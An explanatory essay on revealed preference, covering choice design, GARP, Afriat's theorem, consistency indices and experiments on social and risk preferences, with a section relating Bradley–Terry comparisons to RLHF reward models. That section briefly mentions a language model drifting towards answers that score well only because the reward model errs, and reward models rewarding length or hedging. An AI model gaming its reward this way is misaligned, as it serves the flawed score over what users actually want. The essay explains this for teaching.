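# Choosing choice situations that reveal human values: what revealed preference experiments teach

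## What does a choice reveal about values?

Revealed preference is the economic approach of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. To learn how a shopper values bread relative to cheese, an economist looks at what the shopper bought and what else the same money would have bought. The approach began in the theory of consumer demand in 1938. Economists later used it in laboratory experiments to study generosity and fairness, among other things, and AI developers now train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In an experiment or a training dataset, someone decides which options a person can choose from, and that decision limits what can be learned from the choice. A choice design is the rule that sets the options, either in advance or step by step.

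A menu is the set of options open to a person in one choice. A comparison pair is a menu of exactly two options, and a budget set is the menu of all bundles of goods that a person can afford at given prices and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Economists usually add further conditions. For example, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, require a preference to be complete (of any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). A utility function represents such a ranking with numbers, assigning higher numbers to preferred options. Only the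 order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preference as 1, 10 and 900.

People do not always meet these requirements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may have no ranking between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If forced to choose, that person would still pick one, and the recorded choice would look the same as one based on a firm opinion.

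A utility function rationalises a set of choices if every chosen option has at least as much utility as every other option on its menu. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a function that gives everything the same utility rationalises any choices, because a person who is indifferent between all options might take any of them. To learn something from a choice, an observer therefore needs accounts of the person that could turn out wrong. A value hypothesis is a candidate description of what someone values that is precise enough to predict choices, so it can be tested in this way.

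### Samuelson's proposal

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Nobody could measure it, and by the 1930s the theory relied only on rankings and indifference curves, each of which joins the bundles of goods that a person regards as equally good. In a 1938 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that this change had not gone far enough. Once utility had been discredited as a psychological concept, he said, explaining a purchase by its utility was circular. He also objected to indifference curves, because people cannot discover their slopes by introspection.

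Samuelson started from purchases. Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf and cheese $3 a piece, and a shopper spends $10 on four loaves and two cheeses. Six loaves and one cheese would have cost $9. The shopper could have bought that bundle but didn't, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second. The same shopper should therefore not buy the second bundle at other prices when the first is affordable. Economists call this rule, which anyone can check from receipts, the weak axiom of revealed preference.

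Ten years later Samuelson described the consumer as a "guinea-pig" whose market behaviour reveals a preference pattern, if there is a consistent one. In the same article he credited Ian Little of Oxford with proving that enough "judiciously selected" combinations of prices and quantities, for two goods, trace out the equivalent of an indifference curve. The need to select these combinations judiciously introduced choice design to the subject.

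In 1959 Kenneth Arrow extended the theory beyond shopping, according to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac. Arrow dropped the restriction to budget sets and counted the chosen option as preferred to every rejected one, whatever the menu. With that change, the options can be sums of money for two people, or two answers from a chatbot. Amartya Sen later showed that if the weak axiom holds on all menus of two and three options, longer cycles of preference cannot occur either.

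Scholars disagree about how literally to take Samuelson's 1938 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it as a proposal to define preference as choice and so do away with mental states, and adds that economists have largely not followed it. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, says it is misleading to portray the young Samuelson as determined to eliminate utility, and finds that he advocated ordinal utility (utility as pure ranking) from about the middle of 1938. The disagreement matters for experimental design. If preferring A to B simply means choosing A over B, there is nothing further to infer from the choice. Asking which menus reveal a person's values makes sense only if values underlie choices and choices are evidence about them.

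### Three hypotheses, three menus

Each hypothesis about a person's values predicts which option they will choose from each menu. Once the person has chosen, the observer can rule out the hypotheses that predicted a different option. If all the hypotheses predicted the same option, the choice doesn't help the observer decide between them.

Suppose a person decides how much money they and a stranger each receive, with each option written as (own payoff, other's payoff). A selfish chooser maximises their own payoff, a total chooser maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and a fair chooser maximises the smaller payoff.

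| Menu | Selfish takes | Total takes | Fair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(6,6), (5,5)} | (6,6) | (6,6) | (6,6) |
| {(7,4), (5,5)} | (7,4) | (7,4) | (5,5) |
| {(8,1), (4,10), (6,6)} | (8,1) | (4,10) | (6,6) |

A choice from the first menu doesn't show which of the three choosers made it. The second menu offers (7,4), which has a sum of 11 and a smaller payoff of 4, and (5,5), which has a sum of 10 and a smaller payoff of 5. Only the fair chooser takes (5,5), so a choice of (7,4) could come from either of the other two. On the third menu, each chooser picks a different option, so a single choice identifies which of the three made it.

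A comparison pair can split a list of hypotheses into at most two groups, so separating three hypotheses takes at least two pairs. Two are enough in this case, because {(7,4), (5,5)} separates the fair chooser from the other two, and {(8,1), (4,10)} separates the selfish chooser from the total chooser. Extra options help only if different hypotheses predict choosing them. If (4,4) replaces (4,10) in the third menu, the total and fair choosers both take (6,6), so the menu no longer tells them apart.

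*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) uses a formula that covers these three hypotheses and many others. The chooser's utility is a weighted average of the two people's payoffs. The weight on the other person's payoff is ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind, and a third parameter lowers both weights if the other person has behaved badly. If the other person has not behaved badly, the selfish chooser has ρ = σ = 0, the total chooser has ρ = σ = ½, and the fair chooser has ρ = 1 and σ = 0.

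In these terms, a choice limits the values that ρ and σ can have. The option (7,4) is worth 7(1 − ρ) + 4ρ, or 7 − 3ρ, and (5,5) is worth 5, so anyone who takes (5,5) has ρ above ⅔. The choice doesn't constrain σ, because the chooser is never behind on that menu. Taking (6,6) from the three-option menu puts ρ above 2/7 and σ below ⅓, but many people besides the fair chooser fit those bounds. One of them might have ρ = 0.8 and σ = −0.5, which describes a person who gives a good deal of weight to others when ahead and resents being behind. This person makes the same choices as the fair chooser on all three menus in the table, but a new menu, {(6,9), (5,5)}, distinguishes them. The fair chooser takes (6,9) because its smaller payoff is 6, whereas the resentful chooser values it at 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and takes (5,5).

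So a menu separates hypotheses only relative to a list, and the survivor may be standing in for a rival that nobody wrote down. (If no possible menu would separate two hypotheses, they are observationally equivalent, and better design cannot help.)

### When the menu hides the motive

Experimental economists encountered this problem in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, and some theorists took this as a sign that people dislike inequality. Charness and Rabin objected that rejection also punishes the proposer. In the games then in use, people could reduce inequality by hurting both players only when they also had a motive to retaliate. Dislike of inequality and desire for revenge predicted the same choice, so the good fit of the inequality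 theories was only weak evidence for them.

Charness and Rabin's remedy was a set of 29 games, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. In some games, a player chose between the same two options either after the other player had made a move or with no earlier move. Since the payoffs were the same, any difference in choices had to come from the earlier move. Other games let people lower both payoffs in a way that increased inequality, which the older games had hardly allowed. Participants did this more often than they lowered both payoffs to reduce inequality. Charness and Rabin concede that this comparison, too, has other possible explanations, and they make stronger claims for the shift to "simpler and more diagnostic games" than for their own theory.

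Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* shows how adding an option can clarify the motive behind a choice. Person 2 chooses the payments for persons 1, 2 and 3. Allocation A pays them 9, 8 and 4, and allocation B pays 8 to each. Someone who dislikes inequality chooses B. But B also has the larger total (24 against 21) and the larger minimum (8 against 4), so a choice of B could come from any of three motives. A third allocation, C, pays 11, 10 and 9. It has the largest total and the largest minimum, and it pays person 2 the most. Anyone who still chooses B when C is available must be willing to give up all three for equality.

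Their experiments with students in Berlin show that a choice reveals very little about people's motives when several motives favor the same option. In one treatment, a single allocation had both the largest total and the largest minimum, and it was also the choice predicted by a leading theory of inequality aversion, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Of 68 students, 57 chose it, for reasons the experimenters could not distinguish. In another treatment, one allocation had the largest total, while a different one had the largest minimum and matched the Fehr–Schmidt prediction. This time 27 of 68 students chose the first, 25 chose the second, and 16 chose a compromise between them. Even the second treatment doesn't separate concern for the poorest person from inequality aversion.

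Person 2 earned the same under every option in both treatments, so selfishness could not explain the choice, but with nothing at stake, person 2 might also have chosen carelessly. Engelmann and Strobel checked this with a variant in which the allocation that was best for the others cost person 2 money. About 77 per cent still chose it, giving up 22 per cent of their own payoff.

Within months, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, attributing the result to a strong subject-pool effect because the participants were students of economics and business. A well-designed menu can still separate the motives of the people who choose from it, but those people may not be typical of others.

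### Noisy choices and the training of AI systems

So far each hypothesis has predicted one option with certainty. Real people slip or waver, and a single odd answer should not eliminate a hypothesis for good. The usual repair is to let the hypothesis predict probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, each option has a score r, and the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

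P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two options have equal scores, the person chooses each with a chance of 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. With the Charness–Rabin utilities as scores, all three hypotheses predict a 73 per cent chance of choosing (6,6) from {(6,6), (5,5)}, so neither answer favours any of them. On {(7,4), (5,5)}, the chance of choosing (5,5) is 12 per cent for the selfish chooser, 38 for the total chooser and 73 for the fair one. An observer who began with equal confidence in the three hypotheses and saw the person choose (5,5) would now put the fair hypothesis at about 60 per cent and the selfish one at about 10. One can measure such shifts in belief in bits. The size of a gap in scores, which has no meaning in ordinal utility, now indicates how reliably the person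 follows the ranking.

The same formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting language models to what people want. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then ask raters which of two answers to the same prompt is better, a judgement that is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Next they train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that its scores make the raters' picks as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Finally they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, training can drive the model towards answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about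 them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons determine only relative rewards. If an experiment only pairs answers that are alike in some feature, the data do not determine that feature's weight, and if two features always differ together, we cannot tell from the data which of them the raters cared about.

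Liu and colleagues show how easily this happens with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second, but a rater who cared only about the right name, one who liked longer answers and one who liked caution would all have made the same choice. As evidence about values, the pair resembles {(6,6), (5,5)}. A reward model fitted only to such pairs could reward length or hedging and still predict every choice.

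### Testing consistency and recovering values

A choice design can test consistency, meaning whether any stable preference could have produced the choices. It can instead aim at recovery, which means inferring the preference behind the choices.

Telling hypotheses about values apart and testing consistency call for different menus. The menu {(8,1), (4,10), (6,6)} is ideal for telling the selfish, total and fair choosers apart, but it cannot test consistency, because any single choice fits some preference. If the menu is split into three pairs, the answers can contradict one another. Someone might choose (8,1) over (6,6), (6,6) over (4,10), and then (4,10) over (8,1), a cycle that no strict ranking produces. (For budget sets, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of this kind.) The three pairs also tell the three hypotheses apart, because each implies a different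 order of the options, but they take three questions instead of one.

Recovering preferences without testing for consistency is risky because the fitting procedure returns scores even when there was no preference to find. In the cycle above, each option wins once and loses once, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. From the scores alone, an observer could not tell this person from someone who was indifferent between the three options and flipped a coin each time.

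## How do budget sets test whether choices are consistent?

Budget sets can rule out indifference as the explanation for a cycle of choices. If a shopper passes up a bundle that would have left money over, she can't be indifferent between it and the bundle she chose, because she could have spent the spare money on a little more of everything. This assumes only that people prefer more to less, which excludes a utility function that gives everything the same value.

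At prices p, a bundle x costs p·x. If a person buys x at those prices, the purchase directly reveals a preference for x over any other bundle y that would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), and a strict preference if y would have cost less. Several purchases can also reveal a preference indirectly. If one reveals a preference for x over y and another a preference for y over z, together they reveal a preference for x over z. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a person's choices reveal a preference for x over z, directly or indirectly, no choice directly reveals a strict preference for z over x.

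Two purchases are enough to violate it. Suppose there are two goods and the person has an income of 10 each time.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

The person spent 10 on each bundle when the other cost 8, so the first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and the second reveals the opposite. No utility function that increases with both goods can produce this pair of choices. Someone who took a high price as a sign of quality might well choose this way, since this person bought more of the more expensive good both times. Their ranking of bundles would then depend on prices, whereas GARP tests only whether choices fit a fixed ranking.

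Some violations don't show up in any pair of purchases. Suppose a shopper has $2 on each of three trips and buys a kilo of flour, then a kilo of rice, then a kilo of sugar. On the first trip, flour costs $2, rice $1 and sugar $3. On the second, rice costs $2, sugar $1 and flour $3, and on the third, sugar costs $2, flour $1 and rice $3. The purchases reveal a preference for flour over rice, rice over sugar and sugar over flour, yet no two of them contradict each other. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) reports that Samuelson conjectured that his weak axiom, which compares purchases two at a time, was enough to guarantee a utility function, and that Hendrik Houthakker proved it was not. Dziewulski and colleagues note that it is enough when there are only two goods, so any violation of GARP in a two-good experiment includes a contradictory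 pair.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalises it. Number the purchases, so that the person buys bundle x_t at prices p_t. Afriat's theorem states that the following three conditions are equivalent:

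- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

In the inequalities, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the person then. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more bundle s cost than bundle t on that occasion. If bundle s cost less, this term is negative, so bundle s must have lower utility. If it cost more, its utility may be higher, but by no more than the extra money was worth.

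In the two-purchase violation, the extra cost is 8 − 10 = −2 both times. The inequalities become u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Dziewulski and colleagues' proof shows how to find the numbers when there is no such cycle. It sorts the bundles into layers. The top layer contains the bundles for which the choices reveal no strictly better alternative, and these get a utility of 0. Each bundle in the next layer gets a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the layer above, and a λ high enough to account for the better bundles, which the person did not buy because they were beyond the budget. This continues down the layers until every bundle has its numbers. The procedure would fail if the choices contained a cycle with a strict preference, because utility could never rise around the cycle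 and would have to fall at least once, yet would have to end where it began.

With the numbers in hand, one can write down a utility function for every possible bundle, including those the person never bought:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)

Under this formula, any bundle affordable on occasion t has a utility of at most u_t, and the inequalities ensure that the bundle bought then has exactly u_t, so every purchase was the best available. For example, suppose the person buys (6,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,6) at prices (2,1), again with an income of 10. Each bundle would have cost 14 when the person bought the other, so the two choices are consistent. Setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 gives a utility equal to the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 10, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods.

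Checking the inequalities is a linear programming problem, which a computer solves quickly. By the theorem, any consistent set of purchases fits a concave utility function, one in which extra amounts add less and less utility. Purchases from ordinary budgets therefore can never show that a person's utility isn't concave.

### Measuring how bad a violation is

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and most people who make dozens of choices fail. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index, or efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost no more than e times what the person spent. At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, the purchases reveal fewer preferences, until no violations remain. The index is the highest value of e at which the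 choices pass.

In the two-purchase violation, the person spent 10 and passed up a bundle costing 8. At e = 0.9 the budget shrinks to 9, which is still more than the other bundle costs, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 the budget is 8, exactly what the other bundle costs, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference any longer and the person could be indifferent between the two bundles. The efficiency index is therefore 0.8. In *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues interpret the shortfall from 1, here 20 per cent, as an upper bound on the share of wealth that a person wastes through inconsistent choices.

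A cycle disappears when any one of its links breaks, so the index depends on the link that is easiest to break. If one of the two bundles had cost 9.5 instead of 8 when the person passed it up, the index would have been 0.95, however wasteful the other purchase was. The index also reflects only the worst cycle in the data, so a single large contradiction can lower it sharply, while many small ones may hardly affect it.

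Other measures weight the same mistakes differently. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. In the example it is a half, because removing either purchase removes the contradiction. The money pump index is the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting their inconsistent choices. In the example, the trader could buy each bundle where it costs 8 and sell it to the person for 10, making 4 on total spending of 20, or 20 per cent.

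Any cutoff on the efficiency index for counting a person as consistent is a matter of taste. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, and many experimenters report how many people exceed it. It is more useful to compare people's scores with those of simulated people who choose at random from the same budgets.

### Snacks, videos and ten order sheets

Economists first tried the test on household spending surveys, which suit it badly. Tastes change over the months or years that a survey covers, and people stockpile food. Incomes also tend to rise while relative prices barely move, so one budget often contains all of another, and then a violation can't occur. In an experiment, the researcher sets the prices and incomes and can make the budgets cross.

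*An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (Sippel, 1997) reports experiments in which people chose goods that they then consumed. Students came to a laboratory at Bonn University one at a time and filled in ten order sheets, each with different prices and a different budget. The eight goods were music videos, a computer game, magazines, cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets and salty snacks. Each student then drew one of the ten sheets at random and spent the next hour in the laboratory with whatever they had ordered on it, and nothing else to do. Since any sheet might count, students had a reason to fill in all of them carefully. They made all ten choices in one sitting, typically 30 to 40 minutes, which left little time for their tastes to change.

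Five of the 12 students in the first experiment violated GARP, and so did 19 of the 30 in the second. Two budgets in the first experiment differed only in that all prices and the income were 15 per cent higher in one. Eleven of the 12 students chose different bundles from these two budgets. This doesn't violate GARP, because a student might have been indifferent between the bundles, but it does violate some stricter axioms.

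Most of the contradictions were small. Sippel counted 33 inconsistent students out of 42 under a strict axiom that doesn't allow for indifference. The number fell to 11 with an efficiency level of 0.99, and to four with 0.95. The first budget in the second experiment would buy 50 minutes of videos or a kilogram of sweets, so one per cent of it was worth half a minute or ten grams. Sippel was not reassured, because lowering the efficiency level makes the test easier to pass and the data contained no measurement error to justify this. When he altered the orders slightly to imitate accidental errors, the results hardly changed. He concluded that people are only boundedly rational.

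That is a fair verdict on the exact theory, which allows no errors, but it is much weaker evidence that the students lacked preferences. The median student in the second experiment had one violation of GARP among 45 possible pairs of budgets. Students also never ordered certain goods they disliked, however cheap those goods were. Eleven students in that experiment changed their orders, and none of them had more violations afterward. One went from three violations to none.

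### From ten budgets to fifty

Ten budgets give little data for studying each person separately. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) collected fifty choices from each of 93 students and staff at Berkeley by replacing the order sheet with a graph. Participants clicked a point on a straight line on the screen to divide tokens between two accounts. At the end, the computer randomly picked one of the fifty rounds and one of that round's two accounts, and the participant was paid 50 cents for each token in that account.

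The two goods here are money received if the computer picks the first account and money received if it picks the second. For example, a line that meets the axes at 80 and 60 tokens lets the participant put 80 tokens in the first account, 60 in the second, or any mixture along the line. Putting the same number in both guarantees a payment. If the accounts are equally likely to be picked, putting everything in the account with the higher maximum pays more on average but risks paying nothing. The computer drew each line at random from those that met both axes at or below 100 tokens and at least one axis at or above 50. These lines cross often and aren't tailored to any particular theory of how people handle risk.

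The average efficiency index was 0.954, and 60 of the 93 participants scored above 0.95. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.60. Participants with high scores still had quite different preferences. One always put nearly equal amounts in the two accounts, and another spent nearly equal sums on them. A third participant switched from the safe choice to putting everything in one account once the prices were far enough apart. Before estimating people's attitudes to risk, Choi and colleagues dropped nine participants with scores below 0.80, whose choices they judged too inconsistent to come from a utility function.

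Berkeley students are not typical of the population, so in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave the same task to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each adult made 25 choices. The computer drew the lines by the same rule, but the two accounts were always equally likely.

| | Berkeley | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
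| Participants | 93 | 1,182 |
| Budgets per person | 50 | 25 |
| Average efficiency index | 0.954 | 0.881 |
| Share scoring above 0.95 | 65% | 45% |
| Average for random choosers | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The Dutch participants scored lower even though they had half as many chances to contradict themselves. About 23 per cent had no violations. In Choi and colleagues' comparisons, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points below the young. The gaps between people with less and more education (2.6 points) and between women and men (2.4 points) were smaller.

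In the best-known result of the Dutch experiment, among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose money manager scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Controlling for income from earlier years barely changed the estimate. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, which affects both choices in the experiment and saving over a lifetime. But the main estimate comes from 517 households that reported their own wealth, and the experiment did not assign consistency at random. People who are careful in an online task may also be careful with their bank statements, in which case the index would measure conscientiousness as much as skill in choosing.

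### The same people in the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who score well on one kind of choice should also score well on others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular shoppers at a supermarket chain in southern China. From two years of purchase records, they calculated the quantity and average price of the meat and vegetables each shopper bought each month, which gave 24 budgets per person. The same shoppers then made 22 choices between two accounts in a version of the Berkeley task with 11 options on each budget line.

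The average index was almost the same in the two settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But how consistently someone divided tokens was uncorrelated with how consistently they bought food. Chen and colleagues found the same result when they used the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index or another alternative.

Consistency did carry over to some extent between experimental tasks. Another 302 customers did the risk task, a sharing task in which they divided money with a stranger, and a food task in which they divided a budget between ham and tomatoes. Consistency scores on the risk task correlated at 0.41 with scores on the sharing task and 0.31 with scores on the food task. Sharing and food scores correlated at 0.25. Habits of using the screen may explain part of this. People who picked options near the middle in the risk task were more than twice as likely as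 others to do so in the sharing task (45 per cent against 20).

The correlation may be missing because the supermarket scores are poor measurements. The researchers put the budgets together from monthly averages, so the shoppers never saw them, and the analysis has to assume that people's taste for meat and vegetables doesn't depend on what else they buy. Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending shares among the budgets and compared the resulting scores with the person's actual index. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people did clearly better than their shuffled scores, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket. Supermarket scores from different pairs of years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with each other, so they can't be expected to predict other measures well.

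Noise is probably not the full explanation, though. When the researchers added more assumptions about shoppers' preferences, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, while the correlation with the experiment stayed near zero. They suggest that consistency is a set of skills rather than a single one. This is compatible with the Dutch finding on wealth, since dividing tokens between risky accounts is more like managing savings than buying groceries. But it does mean that a good score on one task is weak grounds for trusting a person's choices in a different one.

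### What a perfect score leaves open

An efficiency index of 1 means that some increasing utility function fits the choices. GARP doesn't limit what that function rewards, so a consistent miser and a consistent philanthropist both score 1. A person can also score 1 while serving their own goals badly. In the Dutch experiment, someone who always put every point in the blue account would have been perfectly consistent, as if they valued only money from that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so about half the time this person would have put everything in the more expensive account and had the same chance of a smaller prize. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 put everything in the blue account almost every time.

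Choi and colleagues devised a check for such cases. When the accounts are equally likely, swapping their labels shouldn't matter, so they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the prices and amounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The two-purchase violation at the start of this section is a choice and its mirror image. Buying (2,4) at prices (1,2) is consistent by itself. Adding (4,2) at prices (2,1) lowers the index to 0.8, because the person could have had the same two possible prizes for 8 instead of 10. In the Dutch data, adding the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733. The check works only because the experimenters knew that an account's colour didn't affect its worth, and no outsider has that kind of knowledge for most questions about values.

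High scores may also come from a rule of thumb. A participant who always splits the tokens evenly never violates GARP. These choices fit a person with an extreme fear of risk, but they equally fit someone who found the task tiring and wanted to finish quickly. Choi and colleagues point out that people may adopt simple rules because a problem is complex, so the preferences their choices reveal may not be their true ones.

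The test also doesn't show that preferences last. It covers only the period in which the person made the choices, and tastes can shift even within that period. When Chen and colleagues merged their shoppers' spring and autumn purchases, consistency fell by slightly more than when they merged random halves of the same purchases. They also found differences between the first and second halves of the experiment. Standard rules for radio spectrum auctions use a version of the weak axiom to reject bids that contradict earlier ones. Boodaghians and Vetta report the argument that these rules should be relaxed because bidders often change their minds about what a licence is worth during the auction.

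A low score doesn't show that a person has no values. They may have misread the graph, or their reference point may have moved between rounds. Sippel repeats Amartya Sen's point that someone who wants to confuse the observer is perfectly consistent when they violate the axioms.

The utility function that Afriat's theorem supplies is one of many that fit the choices. For the purchases of (6,2) and (2,6), the construction above gave the two bundles equal utility. With the other numbers unchanged, the inequalities also hold if u_1 is set to 3, or if u_2 is set to 3 instead. An observer therefore can't tell which of the two bundles this person prefers, even though they passed the test with an index of 1.

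## Could the consistency test have failed?

If one budget lies entirely inside another, choices from the two can't violate GARP. Anything bought on the larger budget was unaffordable on the smaller one, so the choices can reveal a preference in only one direction. An experimenter could offer someone fifty budgets nested in this way, let them choose by rolling dice, and record an efficiency index of 1.

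The power of a consistency test is the chance that it detects choices made without any stable preference. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who makes ten consistent purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that a pass might be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes".

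### The random chooser

Calculating the test's power requires an assumption about how a person without preferences would choose. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely, and showed that they still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. Peck (2006) adds that their average purchases match those of a single person with an ordinary utility function. For example, with an income of 10, random choosers buy (5, 2.5) on average at prices (1, 2) and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would cost 12.5 at the other prices, which is more than the income of 10, so the averages are consistent even though none of the choosers has preferences. Averages over many people are therefore poor evidence about whether any one of them is consistent.

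Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's consumers as a benchmark. The method is to simulate consumers who choose at random from a study's budgets and count how often they violate GARP. It is still the usual way to calculate power.

With two budgets, a random chooser's pass rate can be calculated without simulation. At prices (1,2) and an income of 10, the budget line runs from (10,0) to (0,5). At prices (2,1), it runs from (5,0) to (0,10). The lines cross at 3⅓ of each good. A violation requires the bundle chosen from each line to cost less than 10 at the other prices. On the first line, these are the bundles with more than 3⅓ of the second good, which make up a third of the line because the amount of that good ranges from 0 to 5. The same is true of the first good on the second line. A random chooser therefore violates GARP with probability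 ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, and passes eight times out of nine.

Forgiving small violations weakens the test further. On these two budgets, only 9 per cent of random choosers have an efficiency index below 0.95, and none can score below 0.5. An index of 0.8 would look poor in the Berkeley experiment, but here 96 per cent of random choosers score at least that high.

More budgets give a person more chances to contradict themselves. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which gave the same budget tasks to a language model and to people, 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so passing is strong evidence against uniformly random choice. The average efficiency index was 0.27 to 0.28 above the random benchmark for GPT, depending on the task, and 0.24 to 0.27 above it for people.

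Power can also vary enormously within a single experiment. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tests whether people make decisions one at a time or consider several together. Random choices pass one of its tests, which uses a few decisions, 43 per cent of the time, but they pass the strictest test, which uses the full set, only about once in ten million attempts. If the experimenter allows two errors, the pass rate on the easier test rises to 59 per cent. Reporting that people "passed" both tests without giving these figures would be misleading.

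### Subtracting the easy passes

Selten's *Properties of a measure of predictive success* (1991) proposed a way to score theories that predict a set of outcomes instead of a single one. A theory's area is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. Beatty and Crawford applied this to revealed preference, where the area is the share of possible combinations of choices that satisfy GARP. For the two budgets above, the area is 8/9, the same as a random chooser's chance of passing.

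The score, called predictive success, is the pass rate minus the area. If everyone passes the two-budget test, the score is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A theory that allows everything scores zero, because everyone passes and the area is 1. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013), a survey, notes that Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms and that other axioms would give a different formula. But any sensible formula has to include both the pass rate and the area.

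James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 participants to divide tokens between themselves and someone else eight times. The number of tokens and their value to each person varied. Nine per cent of participants violated GARP, compared with 75 per cent of random choosers. Andreoni and William Harbaugh asked participants to choose between gambles that offered either a larger prize or a better chance of winning it. Forty-four per cent violated GARP, compared with 91 per cent of random choosers. Subtracting the random choosers' pass rate from the participants' pass rate gives a predictive success of 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for the sharing experiment and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for the gambles. So utility maximisation does better in the sharing experiment, even after allowing for its easier test.

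Random choice can also serve as the default hypothesis. Economists usually assume that a consumer is consistent and look for evidence against it, so weak data favour consistency. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) instead assume that the consumer behaves randomly and require the data to show otherwise. With nested budgets, this approach would leave the question open instead of recording a pass for consistency.

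### Where people actually choose

Real people rarely spread their choices evenly along a budget line. If the lines cross far from the options people choose, the test may detect most random choosers and still have almost no chance of detecting a real person who is inconsistent. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, therefore measure power after the fact, using participants' actual choices.

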